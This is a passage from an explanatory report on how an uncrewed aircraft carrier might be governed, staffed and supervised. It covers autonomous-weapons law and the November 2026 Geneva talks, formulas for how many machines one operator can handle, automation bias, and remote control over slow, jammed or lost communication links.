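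The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the law of armed conflict, wants to prohibit autonomous weapons whose effects people cannot predict and those that target human beings directly. It would restrict the others, according to News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). Its 2021 recommendations would let these weapons target only objects that are military by nature, limit how long, how widely and on what scale a force could use them, and keep them away from civilians. People would also have to be able to supervise them, intervene in time and switch them off. Spoljaric (2026), in *ICRC president*, told the UN Security Council on 24 November that no weapon, technology or method of war should take the conduct of hostilities beyond human control.

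Stop Killer Robots, an international coalition of campaign groups, similarly wants to ban autonomous weapons that target people or that people cannot meaningfully control, and to regulate the rest.

These rules would leave an uncrewed carrier a good deal of freedom. A warship is military by nature, so a drone that hunted warships for an hour in an empty stretch of ocean might satisfy all of them, as long as a supervisor could recall it. If jamming made recall impossible, a strict reading of the ICRC's recommendation on intervention would require the drone to break off, which is where Shugart's ship conflicts with the ICRC's limits.

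Other governments think existing law is enough. The United States does not support a ban. In a 2018 paper quoted by the Congressional Research Service, US officials argued that automated targeting can strike military objectives more accurately and with less risk to civilians. The United States would largely leave each state to impose its own controls in line with existing law, according to a Guardian report summarized in Bot Mutiny's *Russia and US Seek to Block Binding Rules on Autonomous Weapons* (2026).

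The law of armed conflict already covers autonomous weapons, and a navy that released a carrier's drones among fishing boats could break it without any new treaty. But the general duty to take precautions does not specify whether a drone may search for one hour or ten, so two navies bound by it could program very different limits. A treaty might not specify the numbers either, but it could require every navy to set limits and show that its weapons stay within them.

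The accuracy argument also depends on the weapon recognizing its target, which is harder over a busy sea than on a test range. The Pentagon uses Anthropic's AI tools on classified networks, but the two fell out partly because Anthropic argued that the technology was not yet reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons.

### The Geneva talks of November 2026

Governments have discussed such limits since 2014 under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty with 128 parties and separate protocols on particular weapons, such as blinding lasers. The parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block an agreement.

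GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), which a group of government experts worked on for three years, could serve as a basis for a treaty. Its December 2025 draft defines a lethal autonomous weapon system as a working combination of weapons and other components that can identify, select and engage a target without intervention. Under this definition, a carrier and its aircraft and robots might together count as one such system if no person chose the targets. If a person chose them, the carrier would fall outside the definition, no matter how much of the sailing and deck work it did alone.

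The group adopted its final report on 4 September 2026, its chair told a United Nations committee. US and Russian diplomats had made deep cuts to the text, spending nearly 15 hours revising it on the last day, according to a Washington Post account relayed in IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards*. They removed a requirement that people review AI-identified targets before an attack, and wording requiring autonomous weapons to be predictable and reliable. The report still treats human control and judgement as necessary for complying with the law.

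The convention's parties then met in Geneva from 16 November for their Seventh Review Conference. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed opening negotiations on rules to prohibit or restrict autonomous weapons. The proposal had wide support, and by the middle of the week Stop Killer Robots had counted 98 states in favour of a binding instrument (*98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*). In October, 163 states had backed a UN General Assembly committee's call to negotiate one, though a vote for a resolution commits a government to much less than a treaty does.

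The proposal failed early on 21 November, when the conference agreed to spend two more years working on a possible accord, without committing itself to binding rules, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026). Magnus Løvold, who works for a group that favours a treaty, reported in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026) that at about two in the morning, under the draft, states were still to "negotiate" an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions". He wrote that Russia objected to both phrases, and that by half past three "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate" and the prohibitions and restrictions had been removed.

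Accounts differ on who resisted. Løvold blames the United States as well as Russia, and Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*, citing Reuters, lists the United States, Russia and Israel as opponents of the plan. Diplomats told the Guardian that Russia had stalled on purpose while the United States looked for a statement everyone could accept, according to РБК-Україна's *Росія не зняла заперечень*. The same report lists Britain, France, Germany, Japan, South Korea and Turkey among the countries that preferred a non-binding agreement. But the Guardian had earlier named France and Germany among 50 states calling for a strict mandate to negotiate. The two countries may have changed their position, or wanted talks without promising to accept binding law.

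The ICRC (2026) regretted the lack of a clear and immediate mandate. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the result a significant achievement and said a binding instrument was still possible, since the experts will recommend the text's legal form. For a navy planning an uncrewed carrier, the result means existing law still governs its weapons, and these talks will probably produce no special limits on area or duration before 2028. Any limits they do produce will need the consent of both the United States and Russia.

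### When a person has to decide

People on both sides of the treaty question often describe machines handling the travel and a person deciding whether to attack. Ukrainian drone makers expect reconnaissance drones to fly without an operator while a human still decides on strikes, РБК-Україна reports. Savitz's uncrewed missile ships would likewise fire only with a person's approval, and the Pentagon official gave a similar assurance about a human in the loop. At Geneva, the United States declined to support a binding treaty but said that Donald Trump and Xi Jinping had discussed the need for human control over autonomous weapons.

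The two sides disagree about when a person has to decide. According to the Congressional Research Service, American policy calls for human judgement about how, when, where and why to use a weapon, but does not require anyone to control it by hand. A commander who marked out an area at noon and told the drones to attack enemy warships there would arguably have exercised that judgement, even if they struck at five o'clock with the link dead. Campaigners for meaningful human control want a person to decide much closer to the strike. The review of targets that was removed from the experts' text in September would have involved a person at that later stage.

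Neither Shugart nor the ICRC has written rules for an uncrewed carrier, but their arguments suggest what each would allow the example ship to do with its links down:

| Action while cut off | Shugart's reasoning | The ICRC's limits |
|---|---|---|
| Steer, avoid collisions, land its aircraft | Allowed | Allowed, since these actions use no weapon |
| Fire at a missile about to hit the ship | Allowed | Probably allowed, for a short time and over a small area |
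| Finish an attack that a person approved | Allowed | Uncertain; depends on how predictable the attack still is |
| Attack warships found in a marked area | Allowed if the orders say so | Doubtful, because nobody could call the attack off |

Finishing an approved attack can still go wrong, though it looks the easiest of the disputed cases. Suppose a supervisor approves a strike on an enemy frigate in harbour. Ten minutes later jamming cuts the link, and ten minutes after that a hospital ship ties up alongside the frigate. A pilot overhead might see the red crosses and turn away, but a drone will do so only if its designers have programmed it to recognize a hospital ship, or to abandon an attack when the scene no longer matches the one the supervisor approved.

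Designers could also make each approval expire. US policy already requires something similar, since tests must show that an autonomous weapon will complete its attack within the time and area its commander intended, or else break off or ask an operator. A 15-minute approval would have spared the hospital ship if the drone was still on its way at quarter past ten. But an enemy who learned the limit would know how long to keep jamming, and a drone that needs an hour to reach its target could never attack without a link. The navy could instead vary the period with the target, allowing several hours for an isolated runway and only a few minutes for a ship in a busy port.

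## Who would watch the robots and aircraft, and how many each person could handle

Any rule about when a person must approve or stop something works only if somebody is paying attention at the time. For the example carrier, those people are aboard the nearby warship, and they oversee 24 aircraft and 30 robots as well as the carrier itself. A navy would have to decide how many people it needs and what each is responsible for.

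### A watch team for the example ship

No ship like this exists, so the team described here is a sketch based on the control posts on today's carriers and research on operating merchant ships remotely.

Remote operators monitor, supervise, intervene and control the ship directly, according to Zhang, Xu and Guedes Soares (2025) in *Review of Explainable Decision Support and Adaptive Human–Machine Interfaces for Automation Transparency*. *Towards Efficient Certification of Maritime Remote Operation Centers* (2025) describes a similar range, from passive monitoring to steering by remote control, and adds that the operator and the software have to coordinate any switch between them. In their review of 100 studies, Zhang and colleagues found that unsafe human actions cluster in these handovers and in emergencies. That is a good reason to settle before each watch who may give which orders and who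 may stop them.

| Post | What this person sees | What they may order | What they may veto |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accountable commander | Mission, threats, serious faults, and who controls each function | Changes of task; transfer of control to the shore centre | Any operation |
| Ship-control supervisor | Radar, cameras, charts, weather and nearby ships | Course and speed | Launches or landings that would need an unsafe course |
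| Engineering supervisor | Power, fuel, pumps, fire and flood sensors | Starting, stopping or isolating machinery; sending a repair robot | Any operation that power or firefighting systems cannot support |
| Deck-robot supervisor | Positions of robots and parked aircraft; deck and hangar cameras | Towing, fuelling, securing and inspection | Robot movements; launches or landings on an obstructed deck |
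| Air supervisor | Each aircraft's position, fuel and faults; the landing queue | Launches, holding patterns, diversions and landings | Any launch or landing |
| Weapons authority | Weapon locations, targets, and the terms and expiry of each approval | Moving and loading weapons; attacks within the commander's orders | Any loading, arming or attack |

Under this scheme, people can stop more operations than they can start. For example, if a towing robot stalls in the landing area, the deck-robot supervisor can call off a landing, but only the air supervisor can redirect the aircraft. This partly preserves the US flight deck rule that even a junior sailor can halt a landing.

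The weapons authority is a separate post because the air supervisor will often be in a hurry, and someone trying to launch four aircraft in ten minutes would struggle to check whether the approval for a target is still valid. The commander could order an attack, but the weapons authority could refuse to carry it out. Legal command of the ship and the loss of the warship carrying all six posts are separate issues.

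One aircraft in trouble can occupy all six people for ten minutes. Suppose it comes back with a missile that failed to release. The air supervisor sees that it has ten minutes of fuel left. The ship-control supervisor turns the carrier into the wind, the deck-robot supervisor clears the landing area, and the engineering supervisor checks the pressure in the fire pumps. The weapons authority reads the aircraft's data to see whether the missile is safe, and later decides whether a robot may touch it. If the data are unclear, the commander must choose between ditching the aircraft and risking the deck.

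### How carriers prepare to control drones now

The air supervisor's post has a close counterpart on today's carriers, in a control room called the Unmanned Air Warfare Center. The US Navy installed the first on USS *George H.W. Bush* in August 2024. In March 2026 the *Roosevelt* became the first carrier with a centre that was fully operational and ready to deploy, according to a Pentagon report quoted in The War Zone's *USS Theodore Roosevelt Is The First Carrier With A Drone Control Center* (2026). The same report gave the end of August as the date for the next one, on USS *Ronald Reagan* (Barrett, 2026).

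People the Navy calls air vehicle pilots will control the MQ-25 refuelling drone from these rooms. Their consoles, which Naval Aviation News describes as cockpits, will run Lockheed Martin software that the Navy also intends to use for later drones. To test the networks, the Navy planned to have pilots on the *Bush* use the real consoles to communicate with a simulated aircraft in a Maryland laboratory.

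The control rooms are further along than the aircraft. The *Roosevelt* has a working centre for the MQ-25, a drone that has yet to land on a carrier. The first MQ-25 built to the production design flew for about two hours on 25 April 2026, with Navy and Boeing pilots controlling it from the ground, according to DVIDS's *MQ-25A Stingray achieves successful first flight, advancing future of naval aviation* (2026). In November, Aviation Week's *Boeing, U.S. Navy Look To Future Of MQ-25 As Carrier Tests Loom* reported preparations to send the drone to a carrier for the first time. The Navy once hoped to have it ready for service in 2024 and now expects February 2029.

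The Navy trains its air vehicle pilots as warrant officers who specialize in the MQ-25, according to MyNavyHR's *Air Vehicle Pilot*. MyNavyHR's *737X Fact Sheet* estimates 15 to 18 months of training and lists 450 planned posts over six to ten years. The Navy intends to buy 76 aircraft, which works out to nearly six pilots for each one. They will not all be on duty at once, since some will be training, ashore or in staff jobs, and some may move to other drones. Still, at that ratio the example ship's 24 aircraft would need about 140 pilots, not counting mechanics.

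Moving a drone around the deck also takes people. Northrop Grumman made a hand-held control for its X-47B, an experimental jet drone that the Navy tested on carriers in 2012 and 2013. Shephard Media's *X-47B UCAS successfully operated by CDU* says that a flight deck director would stand in front of the aircraft and give the usual hand signals, while a second sailor stood behind the director and copied each signal into the control. The War Zone reports that it is still unclear how the Navy will steer the MQ-25 on deck. The example ship would need one person to oversee several robots towing several aircraft, rather than two people to move one aircraft.

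### Who can call off a landing

Before the X-47B went to sea, NAVAIR, the command that develops the Navy's aircraft, used a simulator to study how people would share control of it. The simulator had stations for the carrier's tower, the landing signal officer's platform, the air traffic control centre and the drone's mission control post. The Navy then put the aircraft, its mission operator and the ship's own controllers on one digital network, according to another NAVAIR account.

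On 10 July 2013, off the coast of Virginia, an X-47B made the first two arrested landings at sea by an uncrewed aircraft, using its tailhook to catch a wire on the deck of the *Bush*. It then launched again and came round for a third. Breaking Defense's *Navy, Northrop Score Historic First With Successful X-47B Drone Carrier Landing* (2013) reports what officials told reporters the next day about that attempt. When the aircraft was about four miles behind the ship and two minutes from landing, one of its three navigation computers produced a different result from the other two. The aircraft abandoned the landing by itself, flew past the carrier and reported the fault. Its controllers then sent it to an airfield ashore.

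*Drone Glitch Nixed Last Carrier Landing* (2013) gives a different version, in which the aircraft "was told to abort". The two accounts probably combine separate decisions, because software broke off the approach and people then chose the diversion. According to Nextgov's *Unmanned Aircraft Aborted Its Third Carrier Landing Attempt Following Computer Failure* (2013), the drone pulled up without an order and then waited for a mission operator aboard the carrier to tell it what to do.

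The X-47B drone had made 16 approaches to carriers by August 2013, according to NAVAIR's *X-47B returns to Pax River concluding historic carrier demonstration phase*. Five were planned tests of breaking off the approach, nine were touch-and-goes, in which the wheels touch the deck and the aircraft takes off again, and two were full landings. FlightGlobal reported that another flight to a carrier on 15 July turned back with a fault in its test instruments, so the programme missed its goal of three landings.

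More landings followed that November on the *Roosevelt*, in winds of 28 to 36 knots. On one of those days, a communications fault stopped the controllers from raising the engine above idle, and they took two hours to launch the aircraft, according to USNI News' *Navy Restarts X-47B Carrier Testing* (2013). These trials show that a large drone can land itself on a carrier, but they involved one drone at a time, with a full crew on the ship and a control team devoted to that aircraft.

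The landing signal officer could order the drone to abandon a landing at any point in the final approach, and from November 2013 the tower could also send a digital order. In the last three and a half seconds, only the landing signal officer could do so. Lieutenant Commander James Reynolds, who held that role for the July landings, explained in Tucker (2013), *Talking to No One*, that the system then blocked orders from every other source, including the aircraft's own automatic checks.

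Reynolds also had to give permission for the landing. He pressed the switch that turns on the green lights pilots look for, which also sent the drone a digital signal to continue. In the terms used for weapons, he was in the loop until he gave consent and on the loop afterwards. If the drone received no signal, it would climb away at 200 feet and try again, which is a sensible rule unless the aircraft is short of fuel, when it becomes dangerous.

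The air supervisor of an uncrewed carrier would take over this job from a warship. If the camera picture arrived half a second late, the supervisor took a second to react and the order took another half-second to travel back, only a second and a half of the three and a half seconds would be left for the aircraft to respond. It might be safer to end the supervisor's part earlier and let sensors on the carrier break off a landing after that.

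Reynolds thought a person would always have to be there, because code is fast but does not adapt. Commander Matt Pothier, who ran the Navy's school for landing signal officers, told Tucker that the Navy had tried removing the officers in the 1950s, when new landing lights seemed to make them unnecessary. Accidents rose sharply, and the Navy brought them back. But pilots then flew by hand, whereas the X-47B drone touched down within inches of its planned spots, according to its manufacturer. A drone may not need a person to correct its approach, but someone or something would still have to notice a loose chain or a stalled robot on the deck.

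### How many machines one person can handle

Researchers who study teams of people and robots call this number *fan-out*. The usual formula, as given by Cummings and Mitchell (2008) in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, is:

machines per person = neglect time ÷ interaction time + 1

Neglect time is how long a machine can work alone before its performance falls below an acceptable level. Interaction time is how long a person needs to restore that performance. If each machine on the example ship can run for nine minutes and then needs one minute of attention, one person can handle ten machines. The ship has 54, so it would need six supervisors.

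The formula goes back to Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*. They started from the share of a person's time that one robot needs. If a robot needs one minute in every ten, one person can run ten of them. They wrote "interaction effort" instead of interaction time because nobody can see exactly when an operator starts thinking about a robot. They also noted limits that the equation leaves out, such as how much an operator can remember about each robot and how many robots can work in a space before they get in each other's way. Robots would quickly get in each other's way in a hangar with 24 parked aircraft.

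In *Fan-out*, Olsen and Wood changed the formula after finding that neglect time measured in advance was too high. Operators in their experiments often stepped in before a robot failed, because they saw it heading for a dead end or did not trust it to get round an obstacle. The new formula divided activity time by interaction time. Activity time runs from one command until the robot stops making progress or receives another command.

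The two versions agree only if the robot keeps working while the person deals with it. A car keeps moving while someone steers it, but a factory robot stands idle while someone sets it up. For a robot that stops and waits, the "+ 1" disappears and the example gives nine machines per person, although 54 machines happen to need six supervisors either way.

Ten machines that each need one minute of attention in every ten would take up all of a supervisor's time. Cummings and Mitchell cite several studies in which operators did much worse once they were busy for more than 70 per cent of their time. Limiting each supervisor to 70 per cent would mean seven machines per person and eight supervisors in total.

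The formula also assumes that help arrives at once. Cummings and Mitchell added the time that a machine spends waiting for it:

machines per person = neglect time ÷ (interaction time + waiting time) + 1

Part of that waiting happens while the supervisor deals with another machine, and the rest happens because the supervisor has not noticed that anything is wrong. With two minutes of waiting in the example, the formula gives four machines per person (nine divided by three, plus one). Cummings and Mitchell present this formula as an upper limit on what a person could manage, so under these assumptions the ship would need at least 14 supervisors.

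Waiting time also depends on how many machines each person handles. It might average two minutes when each person has ten machines, and it should fall when each has only four, because the queues are shorter. Olsen and Wood expected interaction time to grow with the number of robots too, since the operator has more of them to check and has to recall what each one was doing. A navy would therefore have to try a team size, measure both times again and adjust, because it could not simply scale up the times from a small trial.

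Supervising aircraft takes different skills from supervising deck robots, so it makes sense to divide the supervisors. If each person handles ten machines, the ship needs three supervisors for the aircraft and three for the robots. If each handles four, it needs six and eight. The commander, the weapons authority and the ship-control and engineering supervisors bring the watch to 10 or 18 people. Filling each post round the clock takes three people, which makes 30 or 54. If each of them also needs 0.6 of a support person, as in the earlier example of a small resident crew, the ship must accommodate 48 or about 86 people, so two minutes of waiting would nearly double the total.

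These totals assume that all 54 machines are working at once, because the navy has to staff the watch for its busiest hour. For much of the day, most of the aircraft would be parked and many of the robots charging, so half the team could rest.

### When several machines need help at once

The average workload per machine does not show how often several machines will need help at once. If ten machines each need help a tenth of the time, at random and independently, two or more will need it at the same time about 26 per cent of the time. With four machines, the figure is about 5 per cent. As machines are added, the frequency of these clashes grows faster than the total work.

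Faults on a ship are often not independent. A bad software update, a jammed positioning signal or a sudden roll could stop every deck robot at once. If six supervisors each had nine stopped machines, and each machine needed a minute of attention, the last machine in each queue would wait eight minutes. With 14 supervisors and no more than four machines each, the longest wait would be three minutes. A robot with its brakes on can usually wait eight minutes, but an aircraft that is short of fuel cannot.

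One accident can also create work for every team at once. If a drone crashed in the landing area with eight others in the air, the air team would have to find each of the eight somewhere to go. Meanwhile, the deck team would be moving robots away from the wreck, the engineering supervisor would be watching for fire, and the weapons authority would want to know what the drone had been carrying, so no team could lend people to another. The formula doesn't account for this because it treats the machines as identical and independent.

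The watch would need people with time to spare and an order of priority agreed in advance, perhaps with aircraft low on fuel first and robots that have already stopped last. Good design can let a machine wait safely for longer, which helps more in an emergency than a faster display. Halting every robot at once would reduce the deck team's workload but would also create dangers.

### What people miss

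Along with the waiting-time formula, Cummings and Mitchell reported an experiment in which 12 people, most of them military officers or trainees, supervised four simulated drones attacking air defences. The drones flew themselves between targets, and the participants changed the drones' plans when something unexpected happened. Each person did two half-hour sessions, one with seven such changes and one with 13.

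Three people used each of four displays. The simplest was a table of times, and the second showed the same information as a coloured timeline. The third also warned of busy periods and suggested ways to avoid them. With the fourth, the computer armed and fired the weapons itself unless the person vetoed it within 30 seconds.

Drones waited mostly because people failed to notice problems, rather than because people were too slow to solve them. Dealing with a drone took 81.5 seconds on average, and queueing behind another drone took 35. When nobody had noticed a problem, the drone waited an average of 264 seconds. Unnoticed problems caused 63 per cent of all waiting in the easier sessions and 72 per cent in the harder ones. When Cummings and Mitchell put the waiting times into the formula, the number of drones one person could handle fell by 36 to 67 per cent, depending on the display. The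 two-minute wait assumed for the example ship cuts the number by 60 per cent, which is within that range.

The display with suggestions did worst. Its users became absorbed in smoothing out busy periods the computer had predicted, and lost track of what the drones were doing. Some suggestions removed one clash but created another. In the harder session, users of this display could not effectively control even their four drones. The automatic display did best, but its users still missed things, and the 36 per cent figure comes from that display.

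With only three people per display, the differences between displays are uncertain, and Cummings and Mitchell warn against generalizing from so few. The simulation also ran several times faster than a real mission, so its times do not apply to a ship. The participants knew that something would go wrong within half an hour, but a supervisor on the example ship might watch robots tow aircraft correctly for weeks. People also stop paying attention when they have too little to do, because they become bored and complacent.

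*Automation bias* is people's tendency to accept what a machine reports or recommends without checking it enough. It was part of the background to the friendly-fire Patriot shootings of 2003. On 23 March a US Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait, killing both men aboard. The battery's computer had classified the jet as a missile that homes in on radars. On 2 April Patriots shot down an American F/A-18 from the carrier *Kitty Hawk*, killing its pilot, after the system mistook the aircraft for a ballistic missile.

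Trained operators were at the consoles both times. A British inquiry found that the Tornado's identification signal had probably failed, and that the Patriot crew's training had not prepared them to recognize false alarms. The US Defense Science Board later described the Patriot's operation as largely automatic, with operators trained to trust its software. Operators who trust the software have little reason to veto its decisions, and hardly any time to do so.

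The weapons authority on an uncrewed carrier could end up in the same position. After the software had proposed 50 correct targets in a row, that person would probably check the next one less carefully than the first. The navy could slip false targets into exercises and record how often people caught them. It could also show the camera picture before the computer's label, so that the person forms a view first. Both measures would slow the work down, so they would suit an attack on a ship in harbour much better than defence against a missile about to hit the carrier.

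### One operator and several vessels

Research on ships gives little support for high ratios of vessels to operators. In December 2025, Christensen, Tufte and colleagues wrote in *Foundation models on the bridge* that they knew of no published demonstration of one operator reliably supervising several vessels with acceptable performance in realistic conditions. They noted that most remote operations centres still have one operator for each vessel.

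In a controlled study by Veitch and colleagues, operators did worse with three vessels than with one. Their performance also depended on whether they had 20 or 60 seconds to respond, and poor decision aids made the task harder. Research on highly automated river vessels suggests that operators will need more than 20 seconds to take control, even in simple situations. A survey about conventional merchant ships put the time needed to respond and understand the situation in minutes, partly because people have to walk to the controls.

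The finding still appears to hold. Published accounts of *Seahawk*'s deployment do not report how many people supervise the vessel or how well they do it, and HavocAI's account of its own software is not a demonstration. Peng, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Are Current Usability Methods Viable for Unmanned Surface Vehicles?*, found much less research on how people work with uncrewed boats than on how they work with aircraft or cars. After interviewing nine engineers and users and watching three kinds of job, they concluded that current boats are poorly suited to beginners who must decide quickly with incomplete information.

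Work on aircraft has gone further. NAVAIR's *Navy demonstrates AI-enabled autonomy for future collaborative combat aircraft* reports that on 11 December 2025 the US Navy flew two jet-powered target drones under autonomous control while a virtual F/A-18 gave them areas to defend against two simulated enemies. A Navy programme official called it the first mission by a fully autonomous aircraft beyond the sight of its remote-control operator. The flight tested whether the drones would follow their orders. It involved far fewer than 24 aircraft, and the announcement doesn't measure how well a person could keep track of even those two.

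The finding on vessels applies only partly to an uncrewed carrier, which is one vessel with many machines aboard. A deck robot moves slowly in a space the navy controls and can usually stop and wait, so ten robots per person may be realistic. A ship in traffic cannot safely go long without responding to its surroundings, and an aircraft in flight can wait only as long as its fuel lasts. The 20-second takeover time is a serious constraint for both.

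Christensen and colleagues propose using software to make the delay before the operator takes over safer. When something unusual appears, such as a boat on fire, an AI model that interprets camera images picks one cautious manoeuvre from a set that other software has already checked, or holds the vessel still, until the operator takes over. They tested the system on 40 harbour scenes and on one small vessel afloat, with a single operator, so they have not yet shown that one person could look after more than one vessel.

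Software of this kind would be least useful during a landing. A supervisor who needs 20 seconds to take in a new situation cannot switch to an aircraft that is three and a half seconds from the deck, so they must already be watching it. At least one member of the air team would therefore have a fan-out of one during each approach. If the example ship landed eight aircraft two minutes apart, that person could do nothing else for about 15 minutes.

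## Remote intervention when communications are slow, jammed or lost

A supervisor on the warship cannot stop a landing, however closely they watch it, if the order to break off arrives late or not at all. Half a second of delay matters a great deal to an aircraft about to touch down but hardly affects the carrier, which runs into problems when contact is lost for minutes or hours.

### From a warning to a completed turn

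Suppose the example carrier is travelling at 20 knots when a fishing boat crosses ahead of it. After the first sign of the boat, eight steps must happen before the supervisor knows that the carrier has turned away.

| Step | What happens | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Detect | A camera picks out the boat | Spray covers the lens, or the software takes the boat for a wave |
| Alert | An alarm sounds at the supervisor's console | Dozens of other alarms bury it |
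| Understand | The supervisor finds the boat and sees that it is crossing | The picture is frozen, old or too coarse |
| Decide | The supervisor chooses a turn to starboard | The supervisor hesitates, or accepts a bad suggestion from the software |
| Authenticate | The console adds proof that the order is genuine | The supervisor's key has expired, or an enemy has stolen one |
| Transmit | The order travels to the carrier | Jamming or heavy traffic blocks it |
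| Execute | The steering gear moves the rudder | The gear jams, or other software countermands the order |
| Confirm | The carrier reports its new heading | The report never arrives |

Suppose the camera and alarm together take three seconds, the supervisor takes 20 seconds to understand the situation and five to decide, and the rudder moves two seconds after the order arrives. The whole response takes about 30 seconds, during which the ship travels about 300 metres. Even the slowest satellite link accounts for less than half a second of that time, so a clearer alarm would help more than a faster link.

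The IMO, the UN's shipping agency, adopted the *International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships (MASS Code)* in May 2026. The code is voluntary and excludes warships, but a navy could borrow its approach to alarms. Under the code, each situation should produce only one alert where practicable. The operator in charge of the task handles the alert, and others may see it for information.

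A frozen camera picture can look like a live view of a calm sea, so the console has to show when the link is lost. In a laboratory test of the MQ-25's control station, engineers simulated a lost link to check that the display showed the loss, according to the U.S. Navy.

Two accidents off California in 2025 show how the later steps can fail. Jeans, reporting for Reuters, described a July test in which a drone boat stalled and, while officials were trying to fix a software glitch, a second drone boat hit it and vaulted over its deck. People knew about the stalled boat but did not keep the other one clear of it. Weeks earlier, a drone boat had suddenly accelerated and capsized the support boat towing it, throwing the captain into the water. A person with direct knowledge blamed both accidents on software failures and human error, including poor communication between the boats' own systems and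 the autonomy software added to them, which a better radio would not have fixed.

Trials with people aboard are weak evidence that remote control works. Defense Daily's *Navy Unmanned Official Optimistic On USV Testing and Improvements To Fix Autonomy* reports that safety staff aboard the Navy's Overlord test ships disabled the ships 13 times in the Pacific. Staff aboard do not need a communications link to do this, so those cases do not show whether a supervisor on another ship could have done the same.

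If no report comes back, a supervisor can't tell whether the order never arrived or only the reply was lost. The supervisor can safely repeat "steer 090", since a ship already on that heading will stay on it. But repeating "turn 20 degrees to starboard" might turn the ship 40 degrees. Orders to an uncrewed carrier should therefore state the result wanted rather than the change to make.

### Four ways to reach the ship

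The warship could communicate with the carrier by direct radio link, through a relay aircraft, or through satellites in low or geostationary orbit. A geostationary satellite stays above the same point on the equator at an altitude of about 35,800 kilometres. Most satellites in Starlink, the largest low-orbit network, orbit at around 550 kilometres.

The curve of the Earth limits the range of direct radio. The range in kilometres is roughly 4.1 times the sum of the square roots of the two antennas' heights in metres. Two antennas 30 metres above the water can reach each other at up to about 45 kilometres, or 24 nautical miles, so the example ship, at 20 nautical miles, is just within range. If the warship dropped back to 30 nautical miles, it would need taller masts or another kind of link.

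| Link | Reach | Shortest round trip | Capacity | Detectability | Exposure to jamming |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct radio | 24 nautical miles | 0.00025 seconds at 20 nautical miles | High; can carry many video feeds | Ships within the horizon can hear it, and aircraft from farther off; narrow beams help | Low at short range |
| Relay aircraft at 10,000 metres | About 230 nautical miles from the aircraft to each ship | Under 0.006 seconds | Moderate; everyone shares one aircraft | High; its signals cover a wide area | Moderate; an enemy can also shoot it down |
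| Low-orbit satellites | Nearly worldwide | 0.007 seconds; several hundredths in practice | High, but shared | Fairly low from sea level, because the ship's beam points upwards | Moderate; the satellites move, but one network fault can cut them all off |
| Geostationary satellite | Most of the world outside the polar regions | 0.48 seconds | Moderate | Fairly low from sea level | High; it stays in a known position, within view of distant jammers |

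The delays include only the signal's round-trip travel time. Processing adds to all of them, and compressing a video frame can take longer than the round trip. The ratings for capacity, detection and jamming are rougher because they depend heavily on the equipment.

Direct radio is harder to jam when the warship is closer to the carrier than the jammer is. A signal weakens with the square of the distance, so a jammer 100 nautical miles from the carrier, five times as far away as the warship, would need 25 times the warship's power for its signal to arrive equally strong, if both used similar antennas. The jammer would also have to be on an aircraft to be above the horizon.

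A shore centre usually has to communicate with the carrier by satellite. Relaying signals by aircraft across 5,000 nautical miles of the Pacific would take about a dozen aircraft in the air at once. Admiral Daryl Caudle, the head of the US Navy, has warned that uncrewed systems proven in Ukraine would face a harder test over that distance, according to Shephard's *Who commands the uncrewed systems when the mothership goes down?*. Long-distance control is possible when nobody interferes with the link. NAVAIR's *U.S. Navy, General Atomics and Lockheed Martin Complete Unmanned Aviation Control Station* (2024) describes a test in which the MQ-25's control station in Maryland commanded a different drone flying in California.

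Link capacity runs out sooner than one would expect from the number of terminals. If each of the example ship's 54 aircraft and robots sent video at two megabits a second, they would need 108 megabits a second in total. In Navy tests in April 2025, Starlink had trouble carrying the data needed to control several drone boats and aircraft, according to a Navy report quoted in Marine Link's *Starlink Outage Exposes Pentagon’s Growing Reliance on SpaceX* (2026). The Navy report also faulted radios from a second company and a network system from a third.

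An order needs far less capacity than a picture. An instruction and proof of who sent it can fit in a thousand bits, which a channel of 2,400 bits a second could carry in under half a second, though it would be too slow for video. Under the IMO code, operators should decide beforehand which data take priority when capacity falls. On a carrier, orders to stop or turn would come first, followed by alarms, still pictures and then live video.

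### Half a second and ten minutes

During the 0.48 seconds of a geostationary round trip, a ship at 20 knots moves five metres, a small fraction of its length and less than any supervisor could correct for. An aircraft landing at 140 knots moves 34 metres. Arresting wires on American carriers are roughly 12 to 15 metres apart, so if someone tried to land the aircraft by satellite, each correction would arrive when the aircraft was more than two wire spacings beyond the position the correction was based on.

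The remedy is to avoid steering the aircraft over a satellite communications link. The Joint Precision Approach Landing System guides an aircraft down using satellite positioning and a short data link to the ship, and FlightGlobal reports that Boeing and the Navy have used it for a simulated MQ-25 carrier landing. A person would then only permit the landing or call it off. Direct radio from the warship is fast enough for that, since the aircraft moves less than two centimetres during the signal's round trip. The shore centre would be a poorer place to supervise landings if it had to use a geostationary satellite.

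During a ten-minute communications outage, a carrier moving at 20 knots travels 3.3 nautical miles. If the supervisors don't know whether it has turned, they have to search a circle of about 35 square nautical miles. After an hour, the circle exceeds 1,200 square nautical miles.

Communications can fail for long periods without enemy action. In August 2025 a worldwide Starlink failure left two dozen of the US Navy's drone boats drifting off California and halted their test for almost an hour, Marine Link reports. Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute, an American think tank, thought a cheap service available almost everywhere was worth the risk. That is reasonable for small boats that can drift until the network returns, but less so for a carrier with eight aircraft in the air.

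A second Starlink terminal would not have helped, because it would have used the same network. If three links each worked 99 per cent of the time and failed independently, all three would be down together for about 30 seconds a year. In war, an enemy would attack all three at once, so their failures would not be independent.

Research on remotely driven cars suggests a way to plan for a lost link. In *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* (2026), Brettin, Salem and colleagues argue that nobody can guarantee a sufficiently reliable link. They would let a car operate only where it could reach a condition of acceptable risk by itself after the link failed. In their example, a self-driving car reaches roadworks its software cannot handle, and a remote driver takes over. If the link fails halfway through the roadworks, neither the software nor the driver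 can bring the car to a safe stop.

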